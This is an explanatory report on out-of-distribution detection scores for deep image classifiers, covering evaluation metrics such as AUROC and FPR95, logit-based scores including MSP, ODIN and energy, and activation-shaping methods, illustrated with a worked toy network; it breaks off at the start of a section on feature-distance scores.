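# Out-of-distribution scores for deep classifiers: logits, features, likelihood and reconstruction, and how far they complement each other

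## What an out-of-distribution score is and how it is judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs unlike its training data. Most research on the task concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Developers usually train and test such a network on pictures from a single source. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption and gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The classifier labels each selfie as a dish because all its classes are dishes.

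An OOD score is a number computed for each input and meant to reveal inputs unlike the training data. In this report, a higher score always means "more like the training data". Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, and an input that scores below it goes to a human or gets no answer. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set out a first set of standard tasks and metrics, and researchers have proposed dozens of scores since.

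### Why a classifier always answers

A deep classifier has two parts. The encoder, which is nearly the whole network, turns an input x into a vector of numbers z, the features. The head is a single linear layer that turns the features into logits, one raw number per class:

ℓ = Wz + b

Each row of the matrix W belongs to one class, and the logit of class k is the inner product of row k with z, plus a constant b_k. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

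p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Every p_k is positive and they add up to 1. The formula has no term for "none of these", so even when every class fits badly, the best-fitting one gets the largest share. Because of the exponential, that share grows quickly with the gap between the logits. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%.

A classifier can be confident about inputs unlike anything in its training set. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a picture of a crab, which a network may confidently place in the class "clapping" although its training set contains nothing to do with crabs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top digit an average probability of 91%, compared with 86% for real digits that it misclassified.

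### What counts as out of distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and an OOD input comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of this in the literature, so they supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. They call a distribution OOD relative to the training distribution if, for any share below 100%, some region of the input-and-label space contains more than that share of the new distribution and almost none of the training distribution. Pictures of cars, for example, are OOD relative to a set of labelled animals. Two distributions that overlap substantially do not meet this definition. The definition applies to whole distributions, but a detector sees only one picture at a time. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) therefore frames the decision as a hypothesis test. The null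 hypothesis is that the input and its predicted label come from the training distribution, and a low score leads to rejecting it.

The two kinds of distribution shift that matter here are semantic shift, where new classes appear, and covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the appearance of the inputs changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a system that encounters a bicycle but has no bicycle class, and covariate shift with a system used at night, when the objects are familiar but the images are dark. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) unchanged, where y is the label, and semantic shift as the appearance of labels that had probability zero in the training distribution. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also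 names label shift, a change in how often each class occurs, but sets it aside because it need not make any individual input look unusual.

Whether a detector should flag a covariate shift depends on what the detector is for, so the same rejection can count as correct in one evaluation and as an error in another. Zhang and colleagues treat rejecting a blurry image of a dog as a false alarm, because the image still shows a dog. Yang, Zhou and colleagues agree for most tasks but make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious operator may want the network to reject anything that differs from its training data.

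The line between the two shifts is less clear than it looks in the formulas. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier trained to separate dogs from vehicles. A cat is a new class, but the network may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is only an unfamiliar kind of animal. They met many such ambiguities when they built a test set of images outside ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of a thousand everyday classes. An earlier OOD set contained "pastry dough", though "dough" is one of the thousand, and human labellers can hardly tell a viola from a violin. Choosing 637 clean classes by hand took them 20 hours, and a final review took another 6.

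Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how far they lie from the known classes. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, 2026) gives the current usage, in which near-OOD inputs are close to the known classes in meaning or looks and far-OOD inputs differ more substantially. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, the near group consists of photographs of other objects, and the far group of digits, textures and scenes. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD as semantic shift alone and far-OOD as semantic shift plus an obvious change of style. That rule does not work well for ImageNet-1K, because its thousand classes cover so much that closeness in meaning is hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues grouped ImageNet-1K's OOD sets by how well existing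 detectors did on them, so the claim that near-OOD is harder is partly true by construction on that dataset.

### One input at a time, on a finished network

An OOD score is computed for a single input, while other methods test whether a whole set of inputs has drifted. *Failing Loudly* (2018) uses a two-sample test to compare a batch of new inputs with a batch of old ones, and *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) looks for drift in successive windows of a data stream. Each approach can miss what the other detects. A thousand slightly darkened pictures may differ clearly from the training data as a group even though none of them stands out, and one picture of a crab among a thousand ordinary pictures hardly changes the group's statistics.

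Most of the scores discussed below are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to an already trained network without changing its weights. *SABRE* (2026) gives the usual reason, that retraining is costly and can be unstable. A post-hoc score also leaves accuracy on known classes unchanged, as long as the classifier's predictions are kept for the inputs it accepts. Several feature-based post-hoc scores still need the stored features of training examples, or statistics computed from them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish post-hoc methods from test-time methods, which use the incoming test inputs to improve detection.

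### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

Suppose four ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three OOD inputs score 0.85, 0.6 and 0.3. No threshold separates the two groups. At a threshold of 0.65, the detector accepts three of the four ID inputs and one of the three OOD inputs. At 0.4, it accepts all four ID inputs but also two of the OOD inputs.

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the fraction of ID inputs accepted against the fraction of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. The example has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of ID and OOD inputs. The ID input at 0.9 scores above all three OOD inputs, those at 0.8 and 0.7 score above two each, and the one at 0.4 scores above one. Thus 8 of the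 12 pairs are correctly ordered, and the AUROC is 0.67. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The digit classifier above gave noise a probability of 91%, but it still reached an AUROC of 90% when Hendrycks and Gimpel used that probability as the score, because real digits mostly got even higher probabilities.

A deployed detector, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, runs at one threshold, and there a good AUROC guarantees little. FPR95 describes one such operating point: set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, and count the share of OOD inputs that pass too. (FPR stands for false positive rate.) Lower is better. Two invented detectors, each with 100 ID and 100 OOD inputs, show how far the metrics can part:

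- With the first detector, 10 ID inputs score below every OOD input and the other 90 score above every OOD input. The AUROC is 0.90. To accept 95 ID inputs the threshold must drop into the bottom ten, and by then all 100 OOD inputs have passed. FPR95 is 100%.
- With the second, 10 OOD inputs score above every ID input and the other 90 score below every ID input. The AUROC is again 0.90, but FPR95 is 10%.

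Real detectors show milder versions of this. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tested ODIN, a score based on softmax probabilities, on a network trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD inputs were photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 89.9%, near the top of the range that Hendrycks and Gimpel had labelled "good" on a scale they called debatable. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, 50.9% of the house numbers were also accepted. A stricter threshold, tuned on a third dataset, cut that to 17% but rejected about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 pictures. In *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on medical tables, two scores had similar AUROCs, but one was clearly better at the 95% threshold.

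The 95% in FPR95 is a convention, and neither metric accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of the other 990 rejects about 50 of them, so even a detector that catches all ten OOD inputs raises about five false alarms for every correct one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to evaluations that pick a new threshold for each OOD test set, since nobody who deploys a classifier knows in advance which kinds of OOD inputs will arrive. They recommend a single threshold for all OOD test sets, chosen using ID data or a validation set separate from the test data.

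### Conventions that differ between papers

In this report, a higher score means a more familiar input. *ViM* and *OpenOOD v1.5* use the opposite convention, so their scores must be negated to match. Without the minus sign, the AUROC of 0.67 would become 0.33.

Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive, and this does more harm because changing the sign of the scores does not correct it. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers choose ID, others OOD, and a few do not specify. AUROC is the same either way, provided the scores change sign along with the labels, but FPR95 is not. *Average of Pruning* (2023) treats OOD inputs as negatives, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted, the meaning used here. *OOD-RL-Bench* treats anomalies as positives, so its FPR95 is the share of clean inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. In the seven-score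 example above, using 100% instead of 95% because the sample is so small, accepting every ID input also accepts two of the three OOD inputs, while rejecting every OOD input also rejects three of the four ID inputs.

### Catching mistakes is a different task

A classifier also makes mistakes on classes it knows. From the start, Hendrycks and Gimpel separated the problem of predicting whether the network will misclassify an input from that of predicting whether the input comes from a different distribution. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) explains that the same AUROC formula applies to both, and only the label attached to each input changes.

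If the network in the earlier example misclassifies the ID input at 0.4 and gets the other three right, the score is a perfect detector of mistakes, because the one mistake ranks below all the correct answers. The score reaches only 0.67 as an OOD detector, partly because it ranks the misclassified input so low. Without that input, the figure would be 7 of 9 pairs, or 0.78. A score can therefore get better at one task by getting worse at the other. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky argue that newer scores did better on older benchmarks because they stopped flagging misclassified ID inputs, not because they detected more inputs from new classes.

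Some authors instead define an input as ID if the network classifies it correctly and OOD if it does not, so the same picture can be ID for one network and OOD for another. From here on, this report uses the older definition by class, which does not depend on the network, unless a source uses the other one.

### A toy network

A network small enough to work through by hand makes the differences between scores easier to see. It has three features and two classes, say cats and dogs. The head has b = 0 and a matrix W with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the cat logit is simply z1 and the dog logit is z2. The third feature, z3, has zero weight in both. Training pictures of cats have features scattered around the mean (4, 0, 0), and those of dogs around (0, 4, 0). The scatter is Gaussian, with variance 1 in the first two directions and 0.25 in the third. Five test inputs will recur:

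| Input | Features | Logits (cat, dog) | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0) | An ordinary cat |
| B | (4, 0, 3) | (4, 0) | Odd only in the feature that the head ignores |
| C | (2.3, 1.7, 0) | (2.3, 1.7) | Something between the two classes |
| D | (4, 4, 0) | (4, 4) | A picture that shows a cat and a dog |
| E | (1, −3, 0) | (1, −3) | A weakly activated input that resembles neither class |

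A and B have the same logits, so any score computed from logits alone gives them the same value. C could be an unusual cat or a kind of animal missing from the training data, and its features are not enough to tell which. Whether D counts as out-of-distribution depends on the definition. It contains no new class, but the training data here are pictures of single animals, which almost never produce both features at full strength. These inputs are made by hand, and how often a real encoder produces anything like them would have to be measured.

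### The families, and what "complementary" would have to mean

Scores fall into families according to what they are computed from. Logit-based scores use the logits or the softmax probabilities and measure, roughly, how strongly the network favours some known class. Feature-based scores compare z with the features of the training data, usually by a distance. Likelihood and reconstruction scores use a model of the data itself and measure how probable an input is under that model or how well the model can rebuild it. Hybrid scores, such as *ViM*, combine logits and features in one formula. Papers differ in how they apply these labels. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, for example, count any method that operates on the last hidden layer as feature-based, even if it only clips features before recomputing the logits.

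Many researchers think that each family of scores detects OOD inputs that the others miss. Wang and colleagues motivate *ViM* by noting that some OOD inputs are easy to detect from the features but hard to detect from the logits, and that the reverse is true for others. *CORE* (2026) argues that all logit-based scores miss OOD inputs that happen to produce confident logits. Neither observation is enough to show that two scores together do better than one.

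To test whether two scores are complementary, we can compare how many OOD inputs they catch, alone and together, at the same false-alarm rate. For one network and one collection of OOD inputs, we set each score's threshold so that the score alone rejects 5% of ID inputs. We then set a rule that uses both scores so that it also rejects 5% of ID inputs in total. The scores are complementary, on that network and for those inputs, if the joint rule catches a larger share of the OOD inputs than the better score does alone.

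Without the budget, almost any pair of scores would pass. Suppose the first score catches 60 of 100 OOD inputs and the second catches 50. If an alarm from either is enough, the pair catches between 60 and 100, or 80 if their misses are independent. But two detectors that each reject 5% of ID inputs may together reject up to 10%. Getting back to 5% requires lowering both thresholds, so each score catches less, which may erase the gain. Another option is to add the two scores, which can catch inputs that each score alone narrowly lets through.

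Average results don't show whether two scores complement each other, since two scores that each catch 60 of 100 OOD inputs may be catching the same 60. Tuning can also make a combination look better than it is. A joint rule has more settings than a single score, so adjusting it on the OOD test inputs gives it an unfair advantage. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work tuned detectors on the test data, and their benchmark sets aside validation inputs whose classes do not appear in the OOD test sets. The better single score must also be chosen without using the OOD test inputs.

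## From 2016: scores computed from the classifier's outputs

The first widely used OOD scores use only a classifier's logits or softmax probabilities. They require no stored training data, and most need only the ordinary forward pass. Researchers first used the largest softmax probability and later used the logits directly. Since 2021 they have also altered the features from which the head computes the logits.

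### Maximum softmax probability

Maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the probability that the network gives to its predicted class:

MSP(x) = max_k p_k

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline and tested it on images, text and speech. Its AUROC was 95% for a CIFAR-10 network with photographs of scenes as OOD inputs. It was also 95% for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, with reviews of other products as OOD inputs. For a speech recogniser, it was 98% or more on recordings with background noise. The AUROC was lower when the OOD inputs were more similar to the training data. It was 75% for a newsgroup classifier tested on five subjects left out of its training, and 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on blogs.

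The CIFAR-10 network gave the scenes a probability of 72% on average, which was too high, but it gave most CIFAR-10 pictures a higher one. The noise in the digit test showed the same pattern. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, equals −log p_y for a picture whose correct label is y, so training pushes p_y towards 1 on the training pictures and others like them, but not on unrelated pictures.

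One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech experiments shows that MSP detects inputs that disrupt the classification but can miss unfamiliar inputs that don't. Background noise more than doubled the errors of the recogniser mentioned above. The same noises hardly affected a different network, whose error rate was 29.7% on the whole clean test set and 30.4% on distorted speech. For this network, the AUROC of MSP averaged only 80%, and it was 68% for restaurant noise.

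*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes more generally from these experiments that a model of p(y|x) can be useful for OOD detection without a model of p(x). It also calls MSP a baseline that is still not trivial to beat.

### ODIN: a temperature and a nudge

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the maximum probability but changed how they computed it. Their method, ODIN, has three steps:

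1. Divide every logit by a temperature T before the softmax, and take the largest probability, S(x; T) = max_k exp(ℓ_k/T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/T).
2. Find the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise S, and shift every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).
3. Run the shifted picture through the network and use S(x̃; T) as the score. The label still comes from the original picture.

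A high temperature makes all the probabilities nearly equal, so it seems odd that it should help. What matters is how it reorders the inputs. Suppose a picture of a dog produces the logits 5 for dog, 3 for cat and −5 for truck, while an unfamiliar picture produces 5, 2 and 2. At T = 1, the dog gets 0.88 and the unfamiliar picture 0.91, because the exponential lets the closest rival dominate the sum. At T = 1000, the dog gets 0.3347 and the unfamiliar picture 0.3340, which puts them in the right order. Liang and colleagues show why with a series expansion. For K classes and a large T,

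S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (K − (1/T) Σ_k (ℓ_max − ℓ_k))

so the order of the scores depends only on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. On ID pictures this average tended to be larger. A dog resembles a cat but looks nothing like a truck, whereas the unfamiliar picture that they plotted had one large logit and a cluster of similar ones below it.

The shift in step 2 makes the score also depend on the size of the gradient. To a first approximation, it raises log S by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. ID pictures tended to have larger gradients than OOD pictures with the same softmax score, so the shift moved the two groups' scores apart.

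For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped TinyImageNet images as OOD inputs, ODIN reduced FPR95 to 4.3%, from 34.7% with MSP. Gains were much smaller when the OOD inputs came from the same dataset as the training data. When Liang and colleagues trained on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and used the other 20 as OOD inputs, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. The best temperature in that test was 1, so the whole gain came from the pixel shift.

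Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, then tested on the rest of that dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives a separate ε for every OOD dataset, and it modifies the pixel shift so that ε can be chosen from ID data alone. Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN on one dataset and tested it on others. On resized TinyImageNet pictures, the DenseNet had an FPR95 of 7.5% with six of the seven tuning sets, including two made of random noise, and 14.9% with the seventh, which contained cropped scenes. The settings therefore carried over fairly well among these seven sets. However, none of the sets contained house numbers, and ODIN failed to detect half of the house-number images in the test by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues.

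### Confidence far from the data

ODIN assumes that the network's outputs differ at least slightly between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that this assumption can fail for very distant inputs. The theorem covers networks built from linear layers and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

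Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Scaling any input x to αx, with α growing without limit, traces a straight ray. Each region is convex, so the ray can cross it only in one unbroken stretch, and since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logits change at constant rates. On almost every ray, one class's logit then exceeds all the others by gaps that grow in proportion to α, so the largest probability tends to 1. The exception is when two classes have identical weights in that final region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable for a normally trained network.

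Temperature scaling doesn't help, because the gap between logits still grows without limit after it is divided by 1,000. Hein and colleagues add that ODIN's pixel shift moves the input toward even higher confidence. They also show that a radial basis function network avoids the problem. Its outputs fade with distance from the training points, so it gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far away.

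However, pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be moved along the ray indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem also concerns the gaps between logits and does not determine their overall level. If the largest logit rises along the ray, a score based on its size will rate the input as more familiar the further it moves, but such a score could flag the input as unfamiliar if all the logits fall and the largest falls most slowly.

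### Back to the logits: maximum logit and energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so the pairs (4, 0) and (1, −3) give the same probabilities. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later work attributed ODIN's success to its high temperature, which makes the softmax score reflect the logits again, and this led to scores based directly on the logits. That account is only partly right, because a high temperature recovers the size of the gaps between the logits but not their overall level.

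The maximum logit score is the largest logit before softmax, so it keeps information about the overall level of the logits. Hendrycks and other researchers proposed it for classifiers with many classes. When a network classifies many similar breeds of dog, it may split the probability between several of them, which lowers MSP even for an ordinary picture of a dog, although the largest logit can stay high.

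Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that draws on all the logits. They borrowed the term energy from physics, where low energy goes with likely states, and defined it as E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k). The score is the negative energy, known as log-sum-exp:

LSE(x) = log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

It has a simple relation to the other two scores. MSP is exp(ℓ_max) divided by Σ_k exp(ℓ_k), and taking the logarithm of both sides gives

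log MSP = ℓ_max − LSE

Liu and colleagues use this equation to explain the weakness of MSP. Both terms on the right tend to be high for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. In their example, a CIFAR-10 network gives a picture of a house number an MSP of 0.99 and a CIFAR-10 picture an MSP of 1.0, but the log-sum-exp scores are 7.11 for the house number and 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 picture.

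The same equation, rearranged as LSE = ℓ_max − log MSP, shows a weakness of the energy score. Log-sum-exp is the largest logit plus −log MSP, a term that is never negative and grows as the network becomes less certain which class to choose. This term can reach log K for K classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

Averaged over six OOD datasets, the energy score reduced FPR95 on a CIFAR-10 network from 51.0% with MSP to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two datasets, including one of texture images, where it dropped from 88.5% to 85.2%.

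The five inputs of the toy network show where the scores part ways:

| Input | MSP | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, an ordinary cat | 0.982 | 4.0 | 4.02 |
| B, odd only in the ignored feature | 0.982 | 4.0 | 4.02 |
| C, between the two classes | 0.646 | 2.3 | 2.74 |
| D, a cat and a dog together | 0.500 | 4.0 | 4.69 |
| E, weakly activated | 0.982 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| Threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs | about 0.84 | about 2.36 | about 2.5 |

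MSP rejects C and D but misses E, whose two logits are as far apart as those of the ordinary cat. Log-sum-exp rejects E but misses C, and it gives D the highest score of all. The maximum logit narrowly rejects C, but log-sum-exp accepts it because of the 0.44 bonus it adds for uncertainty. All three scores miss B. MSP and log-sum-exp miss different inputs even though they belong to the same family and use the same two logits, so complementary scores need not come from different families.

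### Does energy estimate a density?

Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim for energy, that it is "theoretically aligned with the probability density" of the inputs. If that were true, a low score would mean that such inputs are rare in the training distribution, which is what an OOD score should measure. The argument begins by turning the energy into a density:

p_θ(x) = exp(LSE(x)) / Z

where Z is the integral of exp(LSE(x)) over all possible inputs, so that the density adds up to 1. The master's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) writes out how this enters the comparison with MSP: log MSP becomes −log p_θ(x) − log Z plus the largest logit. The algebra is correct, but p_θ is a density defined by the network. Almost any function can define one in this way, provided that Z is finite. The open question is whether p_θ resembles the distribution that produced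 the training data.

Ordinary training gives no guarantee of that. Cross-entropy for a picture x with label y is

−log p_y = −ℓ_y + log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

Adding the same number c(x) to every logit, where c can be any function of the input, lowers the first term by c(x) and raises the second, LSE, by c(x). The loss, the probabilities and the predicted labels therefore stay the same. But because LSE changes, two networks with identical probabilities for every input can have energies that differ by any function of the input.

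In the toy network, subtracting z3 from both logits leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. But B's logits change from (4, 0) to (1, −3), and its log-sum-exp drops from 4.02 to 1.02, so the energy score now detects B. Adding z3 instead raises B's log-sum-exp to 7.02, well above the ordinary cat's. All these versions of the network fit the training labels equally well, so the training data provide no basis for choosing between them.

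Liu and colleagues support their claim with the gradient of the loss, which pushes the correct logit up and the others down. They conclude that training lowers the energy of ID inputs overall. If we treat the logits as free to move, a small training step does raise log-sum-exp, and so lower the energy, whenever the correct class already has the largest logit. However, this argument covers only training inputs and doesn't establish what happens to the energy of other inputs. It also doesn't show that the final energy depends on how common an input is, since the loss can end up close to zero for both common and rare kinds of picture.

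In practice, other parts of training set the level, including weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Adding the same vector to every row of the head doesn't change the training loss, so the penalty determines the shift, and it is smallest when the rows sum to zero. For the toy network, these rows are (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which give the same probabilities as before with half the sum of squared weights. The logits of A and E are then both (2, −2), so their energy scores are equal. Energy's earlier success on E therefore depended on the common shift in the head's rows. With two classes and rows that sum to zero, energy ranks inputs as MSP does, though the rankings can differ with more classes.

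Energy may still be a useful score, because real encoders often produce weaker features for unfamiliar pictures. This would lower the logits, and the results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with that. But the pattern depends on the trained network and does not follow from the loss, so it has to be checked for each kind of network.

Training with examples of OOD inputs does set the level of the energy. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned their network on a large collection of miscellaneous web images, with an extra loss that penalises ID inputs whose energy is above one margin and outliers whose energy is below another. The average FPR95 dropped from 33.0% to 3.3%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the optimal network under this loss has a negative energy that is a linear function of the probability that an input came from the training data and not from the outliers.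 It therefore ranks inputs in the same order as an ordinary binary classifier that separates ID inputs from outliers. The score depends on which outliers the developers chose, not only on the density of the training data.

### Using the whole output vector

MSP and the maximum logit each keep a single number, although the other outputs may also carry information. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) includes a test of a conventional network trained on only 500 handwritten digits, with characters from other alphabets as OOD inputs. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 5.6%, which means that the unfamiliar characters almost always got a larger maximum logit than the digits. On the same network, a score based on the distance from the input's full vector of logits to those of the training examples reached 99.1%.

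The maximum logit failed less badly with more data. With 5,000 training digits, it reached 59.2% on these characters, still below the 71.7% reached by softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Across three training-set sizes and four OOD datasets, the maximum logit did worse than softmax entropy in ten of twelve comparisons on the conventional digit networks.

GEN, or generalised entropy, appeared in 2023 and uses the softmax probabilities of many classes. Its formula is

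GEN(x) = −Σ_k p_k^γ (1 − p_k)^γ

with γ between 0 and 1. On problems with many classes, the sum runs only over the most probable ones. A small γ makes the score sensitive to small departures from a perfectly confident answer. With γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of 0.001 adds 0.50 to the sum, more than half of the 0.87 that a class with a probability of 0.5 adds. MSP would hardly register the difference between 0.001 and zero.

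LogitGap works on the logits themselves. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, noticed that ID pictures tend to have a higher largest logit and lower remaining logits than OOD pictures. Their score is the average gap:

LogitGap(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{k ≠ max} (ℓ_max − ℓ_k)

LogitGap is the quantity that ODIN's score mainly depends on at high temperature, without ODIN's pixel shift. It equals K/(K − 1) times the difference between the largest logit and the mean of all logits. If every input had the same mean logit, LogitGap would rank inputs exactly as the maximum logit does.

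Liang, Hou and colleagues prove a theorem that favours LogitGap over the softmax score when the temperature exceeds 2(K − 1). At such temperatures, the two scores rank inputs in almost the same order, so the theorem compares two nearly identical detectors. The theorem also does not require the two thresholds to accept the same share of ID inputs, which is necessary for a fair comparison.

The more substantial change is to keep only the N largest logits. With many classes, most logits belong to classes unrelated to the picture, and Liang, Hou and colleagues found that the values of these smaller logits overlap heavily between ID and OOD inputs. To choose N without real OOD data, they take at most 100 ID examples, create artificial outliers by blending the examples' features and adding noise, and pick the N that best separates the two groups on average. They report improvements on CLIP, which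 matches pictures with text, and on classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

Neither GEN nor LogitGap can catch E in the toy network, because A and E have the same probabilities and the same gap.

### Activation shaping

Another group of methods changes the features or the head's weights, recomputes the logits and then applies a logit-based score, usually energy. The idea behind the earliest, ReAct, is that unfamiliar pictures can set off a few features unusually strongly, and that these spikes inflate the logits. The four best-known methods work as follows:

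- ReAct (2021) collects the feature values of ID pictures and chooses a high percentile c, often the 90th. It replaces every feature above c with c.
- DICE (2022) leaves the features alone and thins out the head. For each class and each feature, it multiplies the weight by the feature's average value on training data, which gives the typical contribution to that logit. It keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the rest to zero.
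- ASH (2023) sorts the features of a single picture and sets all those below a chosen percentile to zero. One version then multiplies the surviving features by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the original features divided by the sum of the survivors.
- SCALE (2024) computes r in the same way but multiplies all the features by exp(r) and removes none.

For a picture with features (5, 2, 1, 0), ReAct with c = 3 gives (3, 2, 1, 0). ASH, set to keep the upper half, first produces (5, 2, 0, 0). The ratio r is 8/7, so ASH then multiplies by exp(8/7) ≈ 3.14 to get (15.7, 6.3, 0, 0). SCALE applies the same multiplier to all the original features, which gives (15.7, 6.3, 3.1, 0). A picture with activation concentrated in a few features has an r close to 1 and gets the smallest multiplier, which lowers its score relative to pictures with more evenly spread features.

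Because r depends on all the features, a feature that the head ignores can still change the ASH and SCALE scores, though not necessarily in the right direction. In the toy network, if only the largest of the three features survives, r is 1 for the ordinary cat and 7/4 for B. SCALE then raises the cat's leading logit to 10.9 and B's to 23.0, so the odd input looks even more familiar.

*CORE* compares several of these methods on five networks. ResNet-18, WideResNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local filters. ViT and Swin are transformers, which divide it into patches and relate the patches to one another. The figures are AUROCs in percent, each averaged over eight OOD datasets:

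| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Maximum logit | 80.2 | 77.2 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| ReAct | 80.4 | 75.9 | 86.2 | 81.8 | 86.7 |
| ASH | 80.8 | 77.4 | 83.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 |
| SCALE | 81.4 | 78.1 | 86.7 | 71.0 | 85.0 |

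Even the simple scores rank differently on different networks. Energy beats MSP on all three convolutional networks but has a slightly lower AUROC on both transformers. Energy still has a lower false positive rate at the 95% threshold (FPR95) on the transformers, with 60.7% on ViT against 68.2% for MSP.

The shaping methods vary far more. On ResNet-50, ReAct and SCALE improve on plain energy by more than four points. On ViT, SCALE scores more than eight points below energy, and ASH falls to 36.8%. That is clearly worse than chance, because the OOD picture gets the higher score in 63% of pairs, though *CORE* describes the result as close to chance.

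*CORE* explains this by how the features are distributed. Convolutional networks of this kind end in ReLU, so their features are zero or positive, and many are close to zero. Removing the small ones removes mostly noise. Transformers instead pass their features through LayerNorm, which recentres and rescales them for each picture. *CORE* finds that ViT's features are spread symmetrically, with no distinct spikes for OOD inputs. ASH deletes the lowest values, which here include large negative numbers that can affect the logits as much as large positive ones. The ratio r also loses its meaning, because positive and negative features cancel in the sums.

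This account fits ASH well and helps explain the drop for SCALE on ViT, but it fits ReAct less well. If OOD inputs produce no distinct spikes in a transformer, clipping should help little, yet ReAct beats energy by 2.5 points on ViT and 2.7 on Swin. On the convolutional WideResNet, it does 1.3 points worse than energy. ResNet-50 and ViT also differ in much besides LayerNorm, so we cannot attribute the difference between them to normalisation alone.

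## From 2018: scores computed from distances between features

None of the logit-based scores detected input B of the toy network, but a score that compares all of B's features with those of the training data can. In 2018, a score of this kind, based on the Mahalanobis distance, beat ODIN on the standard image tests. Most later feature-based scores either fix flaws in the Mahalanobis score or drop one of its assumptions.

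### One Gaussian per class

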